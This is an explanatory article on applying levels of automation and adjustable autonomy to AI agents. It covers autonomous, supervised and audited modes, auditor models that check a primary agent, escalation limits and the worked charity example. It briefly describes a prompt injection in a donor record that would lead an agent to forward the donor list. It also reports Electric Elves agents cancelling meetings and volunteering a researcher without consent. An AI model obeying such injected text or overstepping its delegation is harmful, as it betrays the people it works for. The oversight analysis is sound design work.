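# Levels of automation and adjustable autonomy as a template for routing AI agent tasks between a primary agent and an auditor

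## What are the autonomous, supervised and audited modes of an AI agent?

Levels of automation are steps on a scale that describes how a person and a machine divide work; the best-known scale has ten. Under adjustable autonomy, the level can change during the work. Researchers developed both ideas for cockpits, control rooms and robots, and designers of AI agents now face much the same choice. An agent may act on its own, wait for a person to approve its proposed actions, or have a second AI model check it, and the arrangement can differ from task to task. The older research offers a template for choosing between these arrangements, along with a warning that people who supervise automation for long stretches tend to lose track of what it is doing.

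### Agents, tool calls and delegation

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a short definition from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses its next step, from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance. There is no agreed definition beyond this, but most versions include planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that someone else has set.

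A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, which might be a file system, an email account or a database. The model writes a structured block of text that names the tool and supplies the inputs, such as a file's location. The surrounding software, or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another call or stops. Any check that comes before an action has to happen after the model writes the request and before the harness carries it out.

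Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with a worker who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the company's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent doesn't have the cap amount, so it may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Delegation means handing over a goal along with some freedom in how to reach it. Here the worker supplied the goal and the agent worked out the steps, including one nobody had planned.

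The person who delegates a task is the operator and is also supposed to oversee the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is about this double role, which arises when agents ask their users for approval. Unlike a pilot, someone who delegates an expense claim usually hasn't been trained to oversee the work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly claims that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can set separately from an agent's capability. It gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. This agent has little capability and a lot of autonomy. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback is the reverse. If the claim is right, a designer can move an agent from one mode to another without changing the model.

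### Who acts, who checks, and when

The same agent does the work in all three modes, and is called the primary to distinguish it from any model that checks it. The modes differ in who checks the primary and whether the check comes before or after the primary acts.

In autonomous mode, the primary agent's tool calls take effect without anyone's approval, though there may be a log to read afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar setting that skips nearly all permission prompts and safety checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't spread.

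In supervised mode, the primary agent waits for the operator's approval, usually through a permission prompt that asks the operator to allow or deny one proposed action. In Anthropic's Claude apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so the agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. One approval can also cover a whole plan. Anthropic introduced plan approval in Claude Code because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and it finds that users tend to want a say most in the overall strategy. However, *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites an empirical study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and concludes that the human checkpoint belongs on the irreversible step.

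In audited mode, a second model, the auditor, replaces the operator in checking the primary's output or proposed actions, though it may pass some cases on to the operator. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this mode in Codex, the company's coding agent. The primary works freely inside a sandbox, a bounded set of files and network permissions. When it needs to cross that boundary, it requests approval, and the harness sends the request to the auditor. The auditor decides whether the action should run and gives its reasons. If the auditor denies the request, the primary must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls this arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox boundary stays the same.

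Timing matters most in audited mode, because an auditor can review an action before or after it happens. Claude Code's auditor can block a shell command before it runs, and it also reviews the work of helper agents once they finish. If it finds a problem in that work, the helper's report still goes to the main agent, with a security warning at the top. A late check is good enough for a draft that someone can correct, but much less useful for an action that nobody can undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about people: if an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

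The modes that products offer do not always match these three. Claude Code's "auto mode", now the default for its interactive terminal sessions, combines all of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, most file reads and most edits in the working folder run unchecked, which is autonomous mode. Most shell commands and network operations go to the auditor, which is audited mode. Actions covered by a user's "ask" rule still trigger a permission prompt, which is supervised mode. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar auditor, also reports that only a small share of agent actions need the auditor's review. A mode, as the term is used here, therefore applies to an action or a task, and one session may use all three within a minute. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also treats autonomy as a harness setting that can vary by task, tool and organisational policy.

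### An example with four actions

Take an agent that does office work and can also write and run code. Its operator manages the donor database of a small charity and asks it to clean up last year's records. The agent reads the donor files, edits a summary document, emails the donors whose details look out of date, and runs a script that deletes duplicate records. One reasonable assignment of modes looks like this:

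| Action | Mode | Who checks | When |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Reads the donor files | Autonomous | Nobody | No check |
| Edits the summary document | Audited | The auditor, which passes doubtful edits to the operator | Before the agent saves the edit |
| Emails the donors | Supervised | The operator, who sees the text and the recipients | Before the email goes out |
| Deletes duplicate records | Supervised | The operator, who sees the list of records | Before the script runs |

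The table is based mostly on whether an action can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that deleting files and sending emails always warrant approval and that reading files generally does not. It also considers the action's effect on other people, its cost, its novelty, and how confident the agent is that it has understood the request. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, likewise lists permanent deletion and sending communications among the irreversible actions that should have a human checkpoint.

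Existing products handle edits differently. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without approval but needs the user's approval to edit them, which then lasts for the session. Claude Code's auto mode allows most edits in the working folder without review by an auditor. Deletion is also less settled than the table suggests. In auto mode, the auditor generally judges deletions, and by default it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session began. A charity that trusted its auditor and kept good backups might reasonably move the last row of the table to audited mode.

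Even the first row carries some risk. Reading doesn't change the files, but a file can contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack the agent. For example, a donor record might include an instruction to forward the whole list to an outside address. The agent would read the record without any check, but the damage would happen when it sent the email, which is a good reason to supervise the email.

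Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls made through the company's API and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. An operator who approved only those would be prompted for roughly one action in 125. The rate for this charity is probably higher, because nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, and an office agent sends more email than a coding agent does. The 0.8% figure is also an estimate, since Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls from limited context.

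### In the loop, on the loop

A person is in the loop when an action needs their approval to go ahead, and on the loop when the agent proceeds by itself while they watch and may intervene. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction. Other sources use the terms more loosely, and "human in the loop" can mean little more than somebody giving feedback at some stage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval in the loop, monitoring on the loop, batch review and AI-assisted oversight as separate forms of human oversight.

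Supervised mode puts the operator in the loop by definition. The other two modes don't specify whether anyone monitors the agent. The charity's manager is on the loop while following the agent's progress on screen, but if the manager is away, nobody is on the loop.

Some evidence suggests that people move from one position to the other as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something needs redirecting. That may well be right, but interruption counts don't measure what people overlooked. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to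 supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These reasons suggest that users were engaged with the work, which is not quite the same as watching for harm.

In audited mode, the auditor is usually another model. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a routing rule that sends some tasks to a primary alone and others to a primary plus an auditor, which is the model with the second-best record on that type of task. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human who monitors the system and can intervene. By that definition, a primary and an auditor running with no person watching have no human oversight, however good the auditor is. They might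 still be safer than a primary with a bored operator, as the EDPS warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

The auditor can bring a person back in, mostly after it has refused several actions. Claude Code returns to permission prompts after its auditor has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Codex interrupts the primary's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Wrongly approved actions don't count toward either limit, so an operator who isn't watching learns about the problems the auditor caught but not the ones it missed.

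### What the operator knows

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. With it, the charity's manager would know that the agent has finished matching duplicates, that two of the "duplicates" are a father and son with the same name, and that the script is about to delete one of their records. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that leaves an operator slow or unable to step in when automation fails. People have fewer chances to learn how a system behaves when they monitor it than when they do the work themselves, and their skills fade without practice.

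Switching between modes could reduce the number of prompts a manager has to review. If the agent reads files alone and an auditor handles routine edits, the manager sees two prompts instead of forty and may actually read them. The manager can then spend the time saved on harmless actions checking the dangerous ones.

The other possibility is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, and so misreads or misdirects it. Suppose a colleague moved emails from supervised to audited mode last week, which removed the prompt before sending. The manager is paying attention but still expects the prompt, plans to correct the wording when it appears, and learns from a donor's reply that the message went out an hour ago.

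## What do the levels of automation describe, and do they fit AI agents?

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles, and how a computer could share that control. They built their ten levels by assigning each of five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to the person or the computer, as Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. The table paraphrases a shorter version of the scale that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000.

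| Level | What the computer does |
| :-- | :-- |
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
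| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises. Level 5 requires the person's approval, and at level 6 the computer acts unless the person objects. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. A level doesn't measure how hard the task is, how well the computer does it or how much damage a mistake would cause. A thermostat works at about level 8, since it switches the heating on by itself and its owner finds out by looking at the display.

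### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mainly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, pointed out that machines also automate the work that comes before a choice. They divided a task into four stages:

- **Acquiring information:** sensing and sorting data, as a radar does when it scans the sky.
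- **Analysing it:** drawing inferences from the data, such as where an aircraft will be in five minutes.
- **Choosing:** picking one action from those available.
- **Acting:** carrying out the choice.

Each stage has its own level, so a system has four levels instead of one. An air traffic system might gather and analyse radar data with a high level of automation but leave the controller to choose an instruction and radio it to the pilot.

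Their method for choosing the levels is iterative. The designer decides which stages to automate, proposes a level for each, and asks how those levels would affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness, skills, and complacency, which is the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a wrong decision or action would be, and revises the levels if these checks reveal problems. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought that high levels suit the first two stages if the machine is reliable, and that risky choices generally call for lower levels, except in emergencies that leave a person no time to respond.

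An AI agent's tool call falls on the border between choosing and acting, which is also where permission prompts and an auditor's advance checks come in. In the charity example, where an agent cleans up a donor database for its manager, the grid looks like this:

| Task | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Update the summary document | Agent reads the files | Agent works out the totals | Agent writes the edit and the auditor checks it | Agent saves the edit |
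| Email the donors | Agent reads the files | Agent judges which details look out of date | Agent drafts the emails and the manager approves them | Agent sends the emails |
| Delete duplicate records | Agent reads the files | Agent judges which records match | Agent lists the records and the manager approves the list | Agent runs the script |

In the grid, reading the donor files is the first stage of all the other tasks, which helps explain how a hidden instruction in a donor record can affect an email. Reading the files had looked like a separate, harmless action when the question was which mode to give it.

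The manager has no part in the analysis. Suppose the agent decides that a father and son with the same name are one person. The mistake happens at the second stage, but the manager's only check comes at the third, in a prompt that lists records to delete. The manager can read the list carefully without learning why the agent matched those two. In this row, supervised mode lowers the level of automation at only one of the four stages, though it sounds like a low level overall.

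The manager can use the criteria from 2000 to decide what to do about it. A match on both email address and date of birth is probably reliable, but a match on name alone is not. A wrong deletion is also serious, because it may be permanent. So the manager might lower the level of the analysis stage too, by having the agent show each pair side by side and leave the name-only matches for a person to judge. The added workload for the manager counts against this change, and would outweigh the benefit if the database held thousands of doubtful pairs.

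### Endsley and Kaber's scale

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also split the work into four functions, but they combined the functions into a single scale of ten levels. They had in mind piloting, air traffic control, advanced manufacturing and remote operation, where people juggle several goals under time pressure. The functions are monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Unlike Sheridan and Verplank, they let the person and the computer share a function:

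| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
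| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The four functions don't include approving an action or telling the operator about it, so a permission prompt has no obvious place on this scale. The agent has generated the action and will implement it, and the operator can only accept or refuse. The closest match is level 7, where the person selects from options the computer has generated, but a permission prompt offers only one action.

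The levels are also only loosely ordered by how much they automate. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting options, but the person again helps generate them. Whether that amounts to more automation depends on which function matters more for the task.

*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) offers a precedent for placing a product's modes on this scale. It matches five of the levels to the automatic flight system of a single airliner, the MD-11. Batch Processing resembled the modes that control speed, heading and altitude. Decision Support resembled programming a flight plan into the aircraft's computer, and Supervisory Control resembled fully automated flight in which the pilot could step in and enter a new plan. Kaber claimed only a resemblance, and anyone mapping the levels to AI agents can't claim much more.

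### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out a five-level scale for AI agents, with each level named after the user's role. Its running example is an agent that helps research a report on generative AI in the United States. The levels differ in who plans the work and in what happens when the agent gets stuck, for instance at a paywalled article.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does much of it. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a page, and acts only when the user calls on it.
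2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks. The agent reports the paywall, and the user decides whether to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
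4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is blocked or needs a consequential action signed off. It asks for a password at a login screen, and otherwise passes over articles it can't open.
5. **Observer.** The agent finds its own way around every obstacle. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

On the five-level scale, "operator" means the role in which the user makes most of the decisions. The charity's manager, who delegated the work, counts as an approver on this scale when approving emails, but is still the work's operator in the wider sense.

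Like Sheridan and Verplank's, the scale is a single ladder on which the person does less at each step, and approval is still a distinct step. But it drops the four stages, so an agent can't have one level for analysis and another for acting. It has no step for a timed veto, and it reduces the old distinctions about who gets informed, and when, to the observer's activity log. It adds the off-switch, whereas at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 the computer ignores the person altogether. The scale also has more room for conversation, since a consultant tells the agent what a good report would look like instead of choosing or approving an option.

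The proposal includes a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they add a user who only approves or rejects, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least involvement that works determines the level. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because the result depends on both. An agent designed to always wait for approval would stall in the first round. An agent that runs alone but does the job badly would also fail that round, and would be rated less autonomous than it is.

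### Where the three modes fall

In supervised mode, the agent carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which is almost word for word level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When the operator approves a whole plan, the plan is at level 5 and its steps are at level 7 or higher. An agent that offers the operator three ways to proceed and waits is closer to level 3.

Autonomous mode covers levels 7 to 10, depending on what the agent reports to the operator afterwards. An agent is at level 7 if it reports every action when it finishes, level 8 if it only keeps a log for the operator to open, and level 9 if it writes a summary of whatever it rates as important. Levels 8 and 9 are easy to confuse in practice because many agents keep a full log and also write a selective summary, and a busy operator reads the summary.

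None of the three modes matches level 6, which guarantees a person some time to veto an action before it happens. An operator who watches the screen and interrupts comes close, but a running agent doesn't guarantee that time. A mail tool that held each message for ten minutes before sending it would meet level 6.

Sheridan and Verplank's levels can describe a single action, while the five-level scale describes the whole agent. An agent whose user is an approver already mixes two modes, since it acts alone most of the time and stops for approval of a few consequential actions. Sheridan and Verplank's scale fits a router better because a router may have to pick a mode for each action.

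Audited mode is harder to place on the scale because Sheridan and Verplank divided the work between one person and one computer. One option is to count the primary and the auditor together as the computer. An action that the auditor passes then goes ahead without the operator, at level 7 or above, as it would in autonomous mode. Adding an auditor therefore doesn't change the level, even if the auditor stops nine out of ten harmful actions.

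The other option is to put the auditor in the person's place. A system where the primary proposes and the auditor approves is then at level 5. This describes the check accurately but no longer reflects the operator's involvement, since the level would be the same if the operator were asleep. The five-level scale has no role for the auditor. Its "user" can be another AI, but it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is still the operator.

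The levels fit even less well when an auditor can escalate doubtful actions to the operator. A large part of the auditor's job is deciding whether to ask for approval before an action is taken, and no level gives the computer that decision. Level 9 lets the computer decide whether to tell the person what it has done, but only after it has acted.

So no single one of the ten levels describes audited mode, but a pair of levels describes it fairly well. An edit to the charity's summary document is at level 5 for the auditor and perhaps level 8 for the manager. If the auditor passes the edit on to the manager, it moves to level 5 for the manager too. Unlike a single level, the pair shows that a check exists and that no person is making it.

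Some researchers describe whole teams instead of ranking automation by level. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe Team Design Patterns, diagrams that show how people and machines divide roles and coordinate. These diagrams can include a third party, but they don't tell a designer which arrangement to choose. The effects on the person are also still unclear, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists managing several AI systems at different levels of automation as a research gap.

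### The dispute over levels

Some critics think designers should stop using levels. In *The Role of Autonomy in Department of Defense (DoD) Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force that advised the US military on unmanned systems recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. It wanted a framework instead that would identify which cognitive work to delegate to the person or the computer, and make the trade-offs visible.

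Part of the complaint was that developers had misused descriptive scales as roadmaps, treating each level as a harder engineering milestone than the one before. They also tended to assume that a vehicle operates at one level. The task force argued that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of labour, which may change from moment to moment.

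Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, agreed with the task force and added their own objections. They argue that "autonomy" covers both self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A single scale tends to blur these two properties. The early Mars rovers had abilities that NASA was reluctant to let them use, because the consequences of failure would have been so serious. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also avoids a single scale, treating autonomy as one of five dimensions, which include goal-directed behaviour and the ability to learn.

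Bradshaw and colleagues also object that the levels aren't consistently ordered, that the right degree of automation depends on the context, and that the levels encourage people to think of simultaneous activities as a sequence. They think the levels give designers little help and are poorly suited to teamwork. Their most general objection is to the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automation changes the job and often creates new work for the person at a bad moment.

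Endsley and Kaber answered the critics in 2018, in papers that the National Academies summarise. They argue that levels give the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects awareness, workload and performance. They add that levels can change during operation, so the scales don't require a fixed division of work, and that designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they accept the scales.

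These replies answer the charge of rigidity well, but they do less to show that the levels are in the right order or that a level means the same thing in different settings. The two sides were also closer than the summary suggests, because Kaber had doubts too. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) set out to address some of Kaber's concerns about the model's usefulness in design. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. According to Canellas and Haga (2020), Sheridan, whose work began this line of research, said in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation".

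### What the criticisms mean for routing

The objection to a single level for a whole system has little force against a router that gives each task or action its own mode, which is roughly what the task force asked for. The objection to roadmaps doesn't apply, since nobody has to treat autonomous mode as the goal.

The point about context is more serious. If a router sorts tasks by type, a category such as "sends email" covers both a note to one donor and an appeal to the whole mailing list. "Deletes records" covers both records that can be restored from last night's backup and records that have no backup. The router could use finer categories, or also check the number of recipients and the state of the backups, but each addition makes it harder for the operator to predict which mode an action will get.

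A router that moves actions from autonomous to audited to supervised as the stakes rise relies on an operator's approval always being a stronger check than an auditor's. That may be true for an email whose tone only the manager can judge, but the auditor is plausibly the better check on the eightieth shell command of the afternoon when the manager doesn't read code. Which one catches more is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between types of task, so a router needs evidence about each type, not just a ranking of the modes.

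The substitution myth applies most directly to the auditor. Moving the charity's edits from supervised to audited mode replaces one checker with another, but it also takes away prompts the manager was learning from. Those prompts showed which donors had moved, which records looked odd, and how the agent handled two people with the same name. A manager who has seen none of the edits has less information for judging the prompt to delete the son's record.

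## Who should change an agent's level of autonomy, and on what signal?

A router that picks a mode for each action needs a rule for when to switch, and either the operator or the machine has to apply it. In adaptable automation the operator changes the level, and in adaptive automation the machine does. But *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, also counts an operator's command as a trigger for "adaptive" automation, so findings about adaptive automation can include results from systems that people switch by hand.

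In a mixed-initiative design, either side can start a change. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a simple version, in which operators choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic control for normal running, but the control system returns to manual by itself after an emergency shutdown. A machine can also be designed to switch only after the operator approves, or to announce the switch and proceed unless the operator objects. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, recommend starting with these two designs when soldiers supervise robots, because both leave the authority with the soldier. They would still let some safety responses start without permission.

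A system that asks permission before changing its level of autonomy is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for that change, and one that allows a veto is at level 6. A system therefore has one level for its work and another for changes to that level. For example, an agent that works alone for hours may still need the operator's approval before it starts working that way.

Adaptable automation gives the operator another decision to make, often at a bad time. A charity manager with 200 edits waiting would benefit most from moving edits to audited mode but has little time to think about it. The National Academies note that operators sometimes become too busy to change the level. Adaptive automation removes that decision but can surprise the operator, who may not notice the switch or understand why it happened.

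When there is no time to ask a person, the machine has to change the level of autonomy itself. For example, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over the controls of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, according to the National Academies, though it may also encourage complacency.

### The signals that trigger a switch

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe four kinds of signal that a machine can use, as well as hybrids that combine them.

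| Signal | What sets off the switch | Main weakness |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Critical event | Something happens in the task, such as an attack or an alarm | Ignores how the operator is coping, and designers must foresee the event |
| Measured performance | The operator's score falls below a threshold | Can take tens of seconds to many minutes to show a problem |
| Physiological measure | Brain activity, heart rate or eye movements suggest overload | Speech, emotion and differences between people also affect the readings |
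| Model of the operator | The model predicts that operators will do badly at this point | Assumes that all operators are alike |

If the score that triggers a change hovers around its threshold, the level of autonomy can change every few seconds, which distracts the operator more than either level would. Taylor and colleagues, whose work O'Hara and Higgins review, suggest waiting briefly to see whether the new state lasts. A workload trigger should also return work to the operator when things become quieter, because the aim, according to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, is to keep the operator's workload within a proper band.

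Three of the four signals concern the operator, while the products that run AI agents mostly monitor the agent. Claude Code, for example, returns to permission prompts after repeated blocks, which is a performance trigger based on the primary agent's performance. It doesn't show whether the operator has time to read the prompts. To measure the operator as well, the charity's software could add a few known mistakes to the approval queue and count how many the manager catches.

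### Why one-off handovers failed in an office

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied when control should pass between an agent and a person in their own workplace. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. Its hardest regular task was judging whether its researcher would reach a meeting on time. The researcher usually knew better than Friday but might not answer its message, leaving colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

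The first version learned two decision trees from each researcher's past answers. One predicted what the researcher would decide, and the other predicted whether the researcher wanted Friday to decide alone. When the second tree favoured asking, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely. The designers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself, and ran the system around the clock. The results included these failures:

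- Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, having generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Asking a person means waiting however long the answer takes, and acting at once means relying on the agent's own judgement, however poor. The five-minute limit only switched Friday from waiting to acting at a fixed time. The limit did not depend on how much harm a mistake would do, or allow for less disruptive options such as one long delay to the meeting.

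The replacement was a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence with two kinds of step. One gives the decision to a person or an agent, usually for a limited time. The other changes the arrangements to make more time, for instance by postponing the meeting. Scerri and colleagues write H(5)A for "give the human up to five minutes to decide, then let the agent decide", and D for a delay. HDHA means ask the human, postpone, ask the human again, then let the agent decide.

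### Calculating how long to wait

A strategy's expected utility is its average payoff over everything that might happen. The calculation needs the quality Q of each party's decision, which reflects both how often that party is right and how much its mistakes cost. It also needs the probability P(t) of an answer at time t, and the cost W(t) of having no decision by then. If the agent asks until time T and then acts:

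Expected utility = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(human) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

The first term covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide late.

Suppose the charity's agent is preparing a mailing and can't tell whether two donors are the same person, while a printer waits for the list. The manager's decision is worth 10 points on average and the agent's is worth 4. Waiting subtracts a total of 1 point after ten minutes, 3 after twenty, 7 after thirty, 15 after forty and 31 after fifty. The total reaches 63 after an hour, when the charity loses its printing slot, and stays there. The manager has a 50% chance of answering in any ten-minute period when at the office and a 10% chance when away. For simplicity, answers arrive at the end of a period.

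At the office, asking for up to twenty minutes and then acting is worth 0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.25 × (10 − 3) + 0.25 × (4 − 3) = 6.5 points. The other strategies work out like this:

| Strategy | Manager at the office | Manager away |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Act at once | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Ask, then act after 10 minutes | 6.00 | 3.60 |
| Ask, then act after 20 minutes | 6.50 | 2.34 |
| Ask, then act after 30 minutes | 6.25 | −0.41 |
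| Ask and wait indefinitely | 4.00 | −31.27 |

An answer from the manager is worth 6 points more than the agent's own decision. When the manager is at the office, another ten minutes of waiting has a 50% chance of producing an answer, for an expected gain of 3 points. The delay loses 2 points in the second ten minutes and 4 in the third, so the agent should stop waiting after twenty minutes and decide for itself. When the manager is away, ten minutes of waiting has an expected gain of 0.6 points and loses at least 1, so the agent shouldn't ask.

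A delay can improve on this. If the printer accepts the list twenty minutes late with a 1-point penalty, the agent can ask, wait twenty minutes for an answer, postpone, ask again for another twenty minutes and then act. That strategy is worth about 6.9 points at the office.

If the harm from waiting grows steadily instead of accelerating, and the chance of an answer stays the same, the trade-off between waiting and acting is the same in every period. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that was right to start waiting should then keep waiting. The charity's deletion of duplicates is probably such a case because it has no deadline, so the agent should leave the prompt open until Monday if necessary. Although high stakes are a reason to ask, an agent may need to act without asking when a decision is urgent. In the researchers' tests of their planning software, Friday asked most often when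 keeping colleagues waiting did moderate harm. When the harm was low, Friday's own mistakes mattered little, and when it was high, waiting for a reply that might not come was too risky.

The designers' calculation also assumed that any answer from the researcher was correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether that researcher will attend a meeting, but less reasonable for permission prompts. A manager who approves a prompt without reading it adds nothing to the agent's judgement, so the manager's decision is also worth 4 points and waiting for it is a pure loss.

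### How the strategies worked in practice

Scerri and colleagues estimated that a researcher took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. With these estimates in the model, acting alone scored 14.8 for a small meeting with the researcher in the office, asking and waiting scored −277, and asking before acting scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the researcher away from the department, acting alone and asking before acting both scored 14.6. No single time limit suits both cases, which explains why the five-minute rule worked for some meetings and failed badly for others.

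The working system used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning under uncertainty, to choose Friday's next step as people moved around. Ten researchers used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most researchers, Friday made at least half of the meeting delays by itself. None of the earlier catastrophic mistakes happened again. These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and the designers were among the users. Some people began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

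### Delegation by calling plays

Friday decided for itself when to ask, but Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, prefer to let the operator decide, and to make that decision quick. They base this on how supervisors delegate to people, sometimes with a word and sometimes with detailed instructions. They also redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorisations for particular tasks, so the whole system does not need a single level.

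Their delegation interface works like a sports team's playbook, in which a short name stands for a plan that everyone knows. The operator and the software need a shared model of how each task breaks into subtasks. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* (2005) describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed aircraft. The operator calls a play named "Airfield Denial", which the software already defines as including flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then leave the rest to an automatic planner. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

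An operator who wants more control can open the flying-in stage, choose whether the aircraft travel in formation, and set altitude limits for take-off. The operator can specify details down to the basic behaviours the aircraft perform by themselves. The planner completes whatever the operator leaves open and reports a plan that can't work, such as one with targets beyond the aircraft's fuel range. Miller lists five things an operator might specify when delegating: a goal, a plan, actions to avoid, actions to include, and a policy that ranks outcomes. This prototype handled plans and required actions.

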